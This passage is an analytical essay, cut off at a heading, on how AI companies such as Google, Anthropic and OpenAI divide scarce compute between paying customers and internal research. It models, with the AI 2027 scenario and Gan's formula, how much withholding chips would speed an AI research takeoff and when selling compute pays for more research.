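Google's researchers compete for chips with its search division and its cloud business, which rents out chips and sells AI services to other companies. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, people at the company say they sometimes feel they lose computing power to paying customers. Inside Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, access to compute affects which projects researchers take on, which leaders they side with and how fast they work. Oren Etzioni, a veteran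 AI researcher outside the company, said of Google's in-house AI chips that "every TPU has three suitors". Google said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute. According to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, Google did not dispute Bloomberg's account and said the whole industry was short of compute.

Google couldn't meet its customers' demand either. ARPU quotes the company's management as saying that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if it had. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud division, which uses some of it to run Gemini, Google's main AI model, for businesses. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind had 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1 to 2.5 million, out of about 4 million that Google had in operation. DeepMind's share includes the compute that serves its models to users. To reach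 the 90 per cent that Dean forecasts for general-purpose AI by the end of 2027, Google would have to take many chips from other uses, including some chips under contract to outsiders.

SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* concludes that the cloud division won this contest. The research firm also judged that DeepMind fell well behind OpenAI and Anthropic between November 2025 and July 2026. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether the cloud division's win caused this, and a lab can fall behind for many other reasons.

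Unlike OpenAI, Google has AI developers, including Anthropic, among its largest cloud customers. When Google rents chips to Anthropic, DeepMind has less compute for research, but Anthropic may use the chips for its own research. Selling agents to a company that doesn't do AI research, such as an insurer, takes chips away from AI research altogether.

In 2026, SpaceX's AI business, formerly the separate company xAI, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100 equivalents, or H100e) and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The business had been using about 615,000 H100e in total at the end of 2025, so it gave up roughly half of that capacity, although it was also expanding Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e. By October, after further deals, Anthropic had arranged access to as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX compute through 2029.

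Meta could also take chips for research from its social media and advertising business. By outside estimates in mid-2025, it used about half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks and half for frontier AI. Later that year, it gave frontier AI a higher priority and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". It also began renting compute from other companies, so not all of the lab's additional chips had to come from the advertising business.

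Anthropic has dealt with the shortage partly by rationing. It introduced usage limits that frustrated many customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. These limits let the company keep subscribers while capping how many chips each one can take from other customers or from research. They don't show that research came first, though, since a company that gave every spare chip to customers would still need limits if demand were high enough.

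Anthropic was willing to pay $5 billion for short-term compute to avoid further cuts to the compute it used for customers or internal research. This spending was the main reason its revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also gives it as the reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss. That is only part of the explanation, because Anthropic would have made a profit without the charges of about $2 billion it also recorded that quarter for matching donations.

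Anthropic doesn't fully control how much compute it gets. Its main suppliers sell competing AI products, and it warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Amazon, Google or Microsoft kept more chips for its own AI work, Anthropic would have to cut some of its planned uses of compute.

### Compared with AI 2027

At the two real companies with usable figures, customers' share has grown since 2024 instead of slowly shrinking as it does in Dean's table.

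| Customers' share of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, in Dean's table | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 26% | about 50% | no figure |
| OpenAI, counting Microsoft's use | up to 41% | up to about 60% | no figure |
| Anthropic | at most about 31% | 40% | probably above 40% |

Dean's row counts chips and the others count dollars, so a gap of a few points would mean little, but the gap for OpenAI in 2025 is about 20 points.

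A rough conversion to chips shows that Dean put too much of the growth in compute into research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the stock grew at a steady rate within each year, it averaged about 214,000 in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025, not far from Dean's 250,000 and 1 million. Applying the spending shares to those averages gives customers about 57,000 H100e in 2024 and 450,000 in 2025, compared with 82,500 and 300,000 in Dean's table. OpenAI's research compute also grew, from about 157,000 to 450,000 H100e, but this was well below the 700,000 that OpenBrain has for everything except customers in 2025.

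One likely reason is that businesses would pay a lot for AI agents before the agents could do much to speed up AI research. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. Parekh credits much of the revenue growth to Anthropic's coding tools. AI 2027 predicted that agents would be worth even more when used inside the company that developed them.

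None of this rules out the larger fall in customers' share that Dean forecasts for later. In that forecast, OpenBrain makes its big cuts only when its AI can do all the coding in AI research, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 figures predate that point. Anthropic clearly intends to reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the company's core business plan, and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The rapid growth in coding-agent use among OpenAI's researchers may be an early sign of the same shift.

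If companies start keeping chips for themselves, they will have more customer compute to take back than OpenBrain does. OpenBrain cuts the share of its compute that serves customers from 28 to 13 per cent, which gives the rest of the company about a fifth more. If a company began with an even split between customers and everything else, as OpenAI had in 2025, cutting the customer share to 13 per cent would give the rest of the company about three-quarters more.

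## How much faster research goes with the compute withheld from customers

If OpenBrain stopped serving customers in late 2027, its research would go about 8 per cent faster. Neither Dean nor Gan states that figure, which comes from putting Dean's compute shares into Gan's formula for research speed. It depends mostly on how much extra compute speeds up research, which nobody has measured well. Other defensible assumptions give figures from about 4 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

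### Gan's formula for research speed

Gan models the speed of research as

speed = φ(F) × (xK)^e

Speed here means how much capability the company's best model gains per month. The terms are:

- F is the capability of that model, on a scale from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks).
- φ(F) is how productive research is when the company does it with a model of capability F. In Gan's scenario this rises tenfold from one end of the scale to the other.
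- K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to making models more capable, so xK is its research compute.
- e is how strongly speed responds to research compute. If e is 1, doubling research compute doubles speed. If e is 1/2, it takes four times the compute to double speed. If e is 0, extra compute does nothing.

Gan sets e at 1/2 and assumes that compute doubles every six months. Over an 18-month takeoff, compute grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better models multiply that speed by ten, so research ends up about 28 times as fast as at the start. He describes these parameters as illustrative.

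On the day a company moves chips from customers to research, its best model is the same as the day before, so φ(F) doesn't change. The immediate speed-up depends only on e and on how much research compute grows.

A common assumption is that e = 1/2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats researchers' labour and compute for experiments as about equally important, which amounts to e = 1/2 if labour stays fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

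But a company with AI researchers can also use compute to add labour. If it doubled its experiments and its AI workforce together, progress would double in both of these models, so e = 1. The real value is probably lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. As Cotra points out, ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

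### Cutting off every customer

The table below applies the formula to Dean's shares, counting training runs, synthetic data, experiments and research automation as research. Monitoring's share stays the same. The last row uses OpenAI's roughly even split of compute spending in 2025.

| Change | Research share | Extra research compute | Speed-up if e = 1/4 | If e = 1/2 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
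| Late 2027: OpenBrain drops all customers | 83% to 96% | 16% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 2024: the same step | 65% to 98% | 51% | 11% | 23% | 51% |
| Late 2027: OpenBrain cuts customers from 28% to 13% | 68% to 83% | 22% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| OpenAI in 2025 drops all customers | about 50% to 100% | 100% | 19% | 41% | 100% |

Dropping all customers in late 2027 makes little difference to the speed of research because OpenBrain has already taken most of the compute it could from them. The third row shows that, with e at 1/2, research in late 2027 would be about a tenth slower than in the scenario if OpenBrain still gave customers the 28 per cent of its compute they had in 2026.

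New chips soon add more compute to research than taking the customers' chips would. OpenBrain's total compute grows by a quarter between the third and fourth quarters of 2027. At that rate, research gets 16 per cent more compute in about two months without taking any from customers. The White House plan to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centres would multiply its compute by 2.5 and, with e at 1/2, make its research 58 per cent faster.

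A company like OpenAI in 2025 has much more to gain. It could make its research 41 per cent faster by dropping every customer, or 32 per cent faster by cutting their share of compute to OpenBrain's 13 per cent. So on this formula, the companies that have sold the most compute could speed up most by withholding it.

### How a small gain grows

An initial speed-up of 8 per cent grows over time, because the company reaches each level of capability a little sooner and a more capable model speeds up the research that follows. The next table compares two companies in Gan's scenario that are identical except that one has 16 per cent more research compute throughout the takeoff. The figures come from solving his equation with e set to 1/2.

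| Months since the Automated Coder | Capability, usual compute | Capability, 16% more | How much faster the second company's research is going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 12% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 28% |
| 17.2 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 75% |

When the second company finishes, its research is going 75 per cent faster than the first company's, and it is ahead by a fifth of the whole capability scale. It finishes after 17.2 months and the first company after 18, a difference of only about 24 days, because progress is so fast by then that the first company covers the remaining fifth in that time.

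The time saved is small. If total compute stayed fixed, a company that is 8 per cent faster at every level of capability would spend about 7 per cent less time at each one, so its whole takeoff would be about 7 per cent shorter, however strongly AI speeds up its own development. When compute is growing, the saving is even smaller, because the slower company does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

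The company also has to start early to save much time. If it waited until month 15 to move the customers' chips to research, it would finish only about six days sooner. A bigger move at the start saves more. In Gan's scenario, where research has half of the compute and customers have 45 per cent, giving research all of the customers' compute from the first day would shorten the takeoff from 18 months to 14.6.

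A difference of 24 days matters more when the competition is closer. OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind, so 24 days makes little difference to who finishes first. In reality, the top US companies are 0 to 2 months apart, and 24 days could determine which of them finishes first.

### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Gan's formula treats research compute as one pool. In practice, the company has to divide it between running AI researchers and running their experiments. The value of extra compute depends on how well more researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and vice versa.

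Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so researchers short of chips can get by with more careful thinking, better-chosen tests and smaller experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a company short of compute for experiments gains little from hiring more researchers. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, like drivers and taxis, where an extra driver is no use without an extra taxi.

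The difference becomes large when AI makes labour abundant. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same. Research effort then grows about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, less than twofold if σ is 1/2, and not at all if σ is 0.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from real companies' choices. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices, and the compute used for training and research at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their regressions have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to only 25.

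The method relies on relative prices. Chips became much cheaper compared with researchers over the decade. Compute and researchers are probably substitutes if companies respond to a change like that by buying much more compute per researcher, and probably complements if companies barely change the mix.

Whitfill and Wu ran this test in two ways and got opposite answers. In the first, the input is research compute, and they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. They calculate this by dividing research compute by training compute, so that a company with bigger models needs more compute for each experiment. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of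 zero would mean perfect complements.

The two results come from the same price history. A unit of computation got cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising faster than wages, they probably can't replace it with labour.

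Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The weakest data is on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, so they assumed that ratio for every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio, though the categories don't match exactly. Many of the wages are also guesses, based on job postings and sites such as Glassdoor.

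The two results have different implications for the takeoff. If labour and compute are substitutes, an AI workforce could keep speeding up progress without more chips, as long as new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, the speed-up runs out unless each advance makes the next one easier. But if advances did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

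Chan and colleagues think it is still an open question whether research needs large experiments. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research might improve the methods for doing this.

OpenBrain partly avoids the problem because it does no giant pre-training runs in 2027, so its experiments don't have to grow. On Dean's figures, its experiment compute rises from 15 per cent of its training compute in 2026 to 175 per cent in late 2027. By Whitfill and Wu's measure, it can then run nearly 12 times as many frontier-sized experiments as in 2026.

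#### What this means for the customers' chips

Dean's split makes sense only if labour and compute are fairly strong complements. In late 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for experiments. It could double the number of AI researchers by taking 6 percentage points from experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, and if each copy added as much labour as the last, research would then go about 35 per cent faster. If labour and compute were perfect complements and experiments were in short supply, research would go 17 per cent slower.

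With Greenblatt's exponents, OpenBrain's best split of those 41 points is about 23 for AI researchers and 18 for experiments. That would speed up progress by about 55 per cent without taking any chips from customers. The estimate is probably too high, because hundreds of thousands of copies would get in each other's way. Still, a company that divides its research compute poorly could gain more by changing the split than by turning customers away.

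A shortage of experiment compute slows the takeoff, but it also makes the chips that serve customers more valuable to researchers. If OpenBrain gave all 13 points of customer compute to experiments, its experiment compute would rise by 37 per cent. If experiment compute were the only limit on research speed, research could go up to 37 per cent faster, compared with 8 per cent in the formula. A company with plenty of AI researchers but too little compute for their experiments therefore has the strongest reason to withhold compute from customers, although chips built for serving are not ideal for experiments.

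### Amodei's case for a mixed split

Dario Amodei has argued that AI companies have good reason not to put nearly all of their compute into research. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that a company expecting fast progress "should just have more than 50%" of its compute in research. Amodei answered that research has "log returns to scale", meaning that each doubling of research compute yields roughly the same gain, so each extra dollar yields less than the one before.

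Amodei's example is a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on research. Raising the research share to 70 per cent costs another $20 billion and gives research 1.4 times as much compute. If returns are logarithmic, this brings only as much improvement as going from $5 billion to $7 billion once did. Amodei thinks the company might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. He concludes that the research share will be somewhere in the middle, "not 5%, not 95%". The 50 per cent figure is stylised, and he says it is "not exactly our target".

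He also says that companies don't fully control the split. They buy compute a year or two ahead, and how much is left for research then depends on demand. If more customers turn up than expected, "research gets squeezed". This fits Anthropic's experience in 2026, when customers' share of its compute probably rose.

Amodei is talking about how good a model a company can train with a given amount of compute, while Gan's formula gives the speed of research. At Amodei's figure for compute growth of about threefold a year, 1.4 times the compute puts a company less than four months ahead of where it would have been. In Gan's formula with e at 1/2, the same shift from 50 to 70 per cent makes research 18 per cent faster for as long as the company maintains it. If AI models do the research, the extra speed also compounds, as in the comparison of the two companies above.

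When Patel pressed him, Amodei said he meant the returns on further spending by a company that already spends $50 billion a year. Patel replied that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high".

Patel's objection is stronger than it may sound, because log returns diminish quite slowly. The value of one more chip for research is inversely proportional to the number research already has, so going from half of the compute to all of it only halves the value of the last chip. Suppose a company is content with an even split, and each chip serving customers is worth the same as any other. If a takeoff then doubled the value of research, the company would do best to give research all its compute. Log returns do rule out a 5 per cent share for research, since the first few chips are so valuable, but they can't rule out 95 per cent by themselves.

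The value of customers could rule it out. A company that turns some away can start with those who pay least, so each further cut loses it more revenue. Amodei makes the related point that a company with no revenue couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year. This financing argument explains why companies sell at all better than the logarithmic returns to research do.

People who expect a fast takeoff accept that returns diminish, but they expect the AI workforce to grow fast enough to make up for it. This requires r, the returns to research effort, to be above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

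This is the best answer to Amodei, but it depends on how much a lead is worth. An r above 1 makes each week saved worth more capability, though the customers' chips don't save a larger fraction of the time. A company that gets there first might also turn its lead into a lasting advantage. The answer is much weaker if compute is a bottleneck.

### Evidence that AI already speeds up research

By late 2026, AI was making a large difference to research inside at least one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024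 and October 2025.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

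The estimate of twice the pace is rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. The result varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. Performance may also improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier work.

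Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most in estimating the value of extra chips.

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, sets out the steps:

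- Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
- Algorithms in turn depend on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
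- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the company needs even more labour to keep up the new pace. Her guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's guess, but people are poor judges of how much their tools speed them up, and her figure could be off by a lot.

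More direct measurements also show gains, but smaller ones. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

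METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covered a single task, and because both groups used AI, the gain over working without it could be larger.

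Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research its model Claude leads. In the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 1 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company presented this as one of three measures that AI developers could publish, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute.

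A share of 26 per cent can't account for a tenfold speed-up by itself. Even if that work took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only about 35 per cent faster. Either AI also greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, or Cotra's estimate is too high.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has doubled progress, or when the company expects it to. On 6 November, Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, but based this on the progress it expected from future models.

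#### How much of the acceleration came from compute

Tadepalli disputes METR's figure of 80 per cent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, so some of the acceleration attributed to AI comes from extra chips. Once he accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. With Greenblatt's exponents, if compute grew in proportion to labour, AI's labour would account for 55 per cent of the joint gain. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent.

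METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which isn't the same as compute for experiments, so both could be right. Anthropic's accounts show that its total compute spending more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Even if customers' share had jumped from 40 to 69 per cent, spending on research would have risen by about 70 per cent. But research compute was already growing before October 2025, and it could help explain an acceleration only if it then grew faster than before. The public accounts don't show whether it did.

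If Tadepalli is right, chips matter more to research than METR's headline implies, and so does the decision to withhold them from customers. He argues that his result favours rules that restrict research compute. If METR is right, most of the gain came from AI labour, which may have needed relatively few chips. Those chips could have been extremely valuable to Anthropic even if additional ones would have been worth much less.

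Suppose a company cut customers' share of its compute from half to 13 per cent. With Greenblatt's exponents, its algorithms would improve about 28 per cent faster if it used the extra chips only for experiments, and up to 74 per cent faster if it could also expand its AI workforce in proportion.

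## What compute earns from customers, and when revenue buys more research

On AI 2027's figures, an H100e that serves customers in 2027 earns enough to pay for about seven H100e. A company could therefore sell one chip's time and use the revenue to get far more research compute than it gave up, but only if the new compute is available before the takeoff ends. Renting existing chips can be fast enough, but a data centre ordered during a nine-month takeoff would be finished too late.

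### Revenue per chip in AI 2027

Dean forecasts OpenBrain's revenue and its use of compute in separate tables. He doesn't calculate revenue per chip, but it can be worked out from them. In 2024 the leading company earns $4 billion and uses 33 per cent of its 250,000 H100e to serve customers, so each of those 82,500 chips earns about $48,000 that year. In 2027 the number of chips serving customers is 1.4, 1.71, 2.16 and 1.95 million in the four quarters, an average of 1.8 million. Revenue that year is $140 billion, or about $78,000 for each of these chips.

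The cost is less clear because Dean's two tables give different totals. His usage table has OpenBrain spending $20, $25, $30 and $45 billion on compute in the four quarters of 2027, or $120 billion in all. Spread over an average of 10.75 million H100e, that is about $11,000 per chip. His financial table gives $100 billion for the same year, or about $9,300 per chip. The revenue from selling one chip's compute therefore covers the cost of seven chips at the higher figure and eight at the lower.

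| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| H100e serving customers | 82,500 | 300,000 | 1.12 million | 1.8 million |
| Revenue per H100e serving customers | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |
| Cost per H100e, usage table | $22,000 | $12,500 | $7,500 | $11,000 |
| Cost per H100e, financial table | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |
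| Chips that one chip sold pays for | 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.9 to 3.7 | 4.0 to 5.4 | 7.0 to 8.3 |

The seven chips include the one that earned the money, since OpenBrain has to pay for that one too. But a chip used for research costs just as much and earns nothing, so the company gives up the full $78,000 by keeping a chip for research.

The 2027 figure is the least reliable in the table, because revenue per chip almost doubles in the same year that OpenBrain starts holding back its best models. If revenue per chip had stayed at the 2026 level of $40,000, one chip serving customers in 2027 would pay for fewer than four chips.

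On the other hand, $78,000 looks cheap for what a chip could do by then. Dean forecasts 600,000 AI researchers running on 900,000 H100e in late 2027, or 1.5 H100e each. At $78,000 per H100e, each researcher would cost a customer $117,000 a year. That is an ordinary professional salary in the United States, for an AI that thinks tens of times faster than a person. OpenBrain could charge more, but how much more would depend on what its rivals were selling.

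The ratio also determines the smallest share of its compute a company can sell and still cover its compute bill. If the revenue from one chip pays for seven, that share is a seventh, or 14 per cent. OpenBrain sells 17 per cent on average in 2027 and 13 per cent in the last quarter. In Dean's forecast, customers therefore pay for nearly all of OpenBrain's compute even when they get very little of it, which is why OpenBrain can afford to cut their share.

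### What real chips have earned

Real companies have earned less per chip than OpenBrain does. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to Dean's $14 billion. But OpenAI needed roughly 450,000 H100e to earn it, compared with Dean's 300,000, so it earned $29,000 per chip instead of $47,000. OpenAI's compute also cost more than he expected, at about $18,000 per H100e, so the revenue from each chip used to serve customers covered the cost of 1.6 chips.

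Anthropic was in much the same position that year, with a ratio of 1.7 on Epoch AI's figures.

Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending improved in 2026. Its revenue was 2.08 times its total compute bill in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, according to Sacra's account of its filing. If serving customers made up 40 to 69 per cent of that bill, each dollar spent on serving them brought in $3.00 to $5.20 in the second quarter and $2.50 to $4.30 in the third.

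| | Chips that one chip sold pays for | Share a company must sell to cover its compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 2.5 to 4.3 | 23% to 40% |
| Amodei's stylised company | 3 | 33% |
| OpenBrain, 2027 | 7.0 to 8.3 | 12% to 14% |

The fourth row comes from Amodei's interview with Patel, in which Amodei imagines a company that spends $50 billion on serving customers and earns $150 billion from them.

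Revenue also has to pay for things other than compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute, and its adjusted operating margin (which leaves out share-based pay and donations) was 15 per cent. The remaining 27 per cent went on staff, sales and everything else. A few of those costs, such as the cut that cloud companies keep, rise with every sale, but most salaries don't. One extra sale therefore leaves between 73 and 100 per cent of its price after non-compute costs.

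These are all averages, and a company deciding how to use one more chip should look at its least valuable customers. At OpenAI, those are the people who use ChatGPT for free. At Anthropic, about 11,900 large customers bring in 74 per cent of revenue, and about 40 million small ones bring in the rest. Freeing up chips by cutting off a big company's coding agents would cost far more than cutting off free or small customers.

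### The revenue forecast has held up

Dean's revenue figures for 2027 rely on a forecast by FutureSearch, which had OpenBrain reaching $100 billion a year in mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at the companies that had grown fastest from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, and found that the climb has been getting faster. Making that climb in four years would be a record, but in line with the trend. FutureSearch then estimated which AI agents customers would want most, from customer service representatives to researchers, and what each might sell for.

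Anthropic, the actual leader, is ahead of this schedule. Sacra estimates that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $80 billion by the end of October 2026, while Dean expected the leading company to reach $50 billion at the end of that year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August.

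Comparing the two companies' revenue takes some care, because Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys its models through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth has also slowed, with Anthropic's revenue rising by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. Still, nothing so far suggests that FutureSearch was too optimistic about demand, though Dean's forecast of revenue per chip looks too high.

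### A break-even test

Suppose a company in the middle of a takeoff moves one chip from research to customers for a month. Whether its research gains depends on four numbers:

- r, what the chip earns from customers in that month
- c, what it costs to have a chip for a month
- L, the delay in months between earning the money and having extra chips at work
- T, the number of months of takeoff that remain

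The company gives up one chip-month of research now and can pay for r/c chip-months later. If L is greater than T, those chips arrive too late and the sale has only slowed the company's research.

If L is less than T, the company still has to allow for the fact that a chip is worth less to it later. In Gan's formula, where research speed is proportional to (xK)^e, one extra chip adds an amount proportional to (xK)^(e−1). With his settings (e at 1/2 and compute doubling every six months), the company has four times as much compute a year later, and an extra chip adds half as much. For a company that wants to finish the takeoff as early as possible, the test is therefore

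r/c > 2^(L/12)

The ratio has to be above 1.06 if the delay is one month, above 2 if it is a year and above 4 if it is two years. These thresholds stay the same even as the company's models improve. A chip that runs early, with a weaker model, adds less capability, but the company keeps that small head start through the later months, when progress is faster.

If r/c is seven, the second condition holds for any delay up to almost three years, so OpenBrain only needs the chips to arrive before the takeoff ends. If r/c is 1.6, as it was for OpenAI in 2025, the delay can't be longer than about eight months, even in a long takeoff.

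#### Renting chips within weeks

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder (the scenario's name for the Automated Coder) arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. A chip that serves customers for all nine months takes nine chip-months away from research. If OpenBrain can spend its revenue on rented chips within a month, the first eight months of the chip's revenue arrive in time to be useful and pay for about 55 chip-months. Even at the bottom of Anthropic's range for the third quarter of 2026, they would pay for 20.

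On these numbers, selling a chip's compute to customers is much better for research than reserving the chip for internal use, until the last month, when there is no time left to spend the money.

Large amounts of compute can be rented at short notice, as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows. But either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If the chips became much more valuable during a takeoff, SpaceX could take them back within three months, a third of the time that AI 2027 allows for the takeoff.

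If Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is as large as Colossus 1, the price of $15 billion a year comes to about $25,000 per H100e, more than double Dean's figure for 2027.

A ratio of seven can't hold for millions of chips. If OpenBrain moved another million H100e from research to customers and still earned $78,000 on each, it would have the money for seven million more. Dean expects the world to produce 60 million H100e in 2027, so OpenBrain would be trying to get more than a tenth of the year's output at short notice. It would push up the rent and run out of customers willing to pay the old price long before that.

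#### Building data centres

Amodei told Patel that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. The next table shows how many months of sales would come early enough to pay for chips that arrive before the takeoff ends.

| Delay | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (renting) | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 12 months | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 12 |

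In AI 2027's nine-month takeoff, sales made after the superhuman coder arrives come too late to pay for a new data centre that could help. To have one running in March 2027, OpenBrain must order it between March 2025 and March 2026. It must therefore fund the chips it builds with revenue it earns or can promise well before the takeoff. At that stage, its models aren't yet good enough to do the research, and it gains less by keeping chips from customers.

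Even the six months in the middle column assume that the company pays for chips as it uses them. If it has to buy them outright, selling compares less well with research. Dean's forecast of $1 trillion in data-centre spending for 60 million H100e comes to about $17,000 per H100e. A chip serving customers in 2027 earns $6,500 a month, enough to buy two-fifths of an H100e. Under Gan's settings, that fraction of a chip would have to run for just over six months to make up for the month of research lost, but if it starts 12 months late in an 18-month takeoff, it can run for six months at most.

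Leases avoid this problem, but the company must then pay for chips during the months it runs them. If it stopped selling at the start of a takeoff, it would still owe rent on the chips it had ordered earlier. OpenBrain's $140 billion from customers in 2027 is more than its whole compute bill, and it earns this with only 17 per cent of its chips. Without savings or investors, it couldn't move those chips to research, because it needs the revenue from them to pay for the other 83 per cent.

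Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September 2026, including unused credit, according to Sacra. Its committed payments over nine months would be about $52 billion, and its other running costs might add $14 billion. So Anthropic could probably have paid for a nine-month takeoff without any customers, as long as it didn't order much more compute. If a company that rich keeps a chip for internal research, the lost revenue may not reduce how many chips it can get.

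### When there are no spare chips to buy

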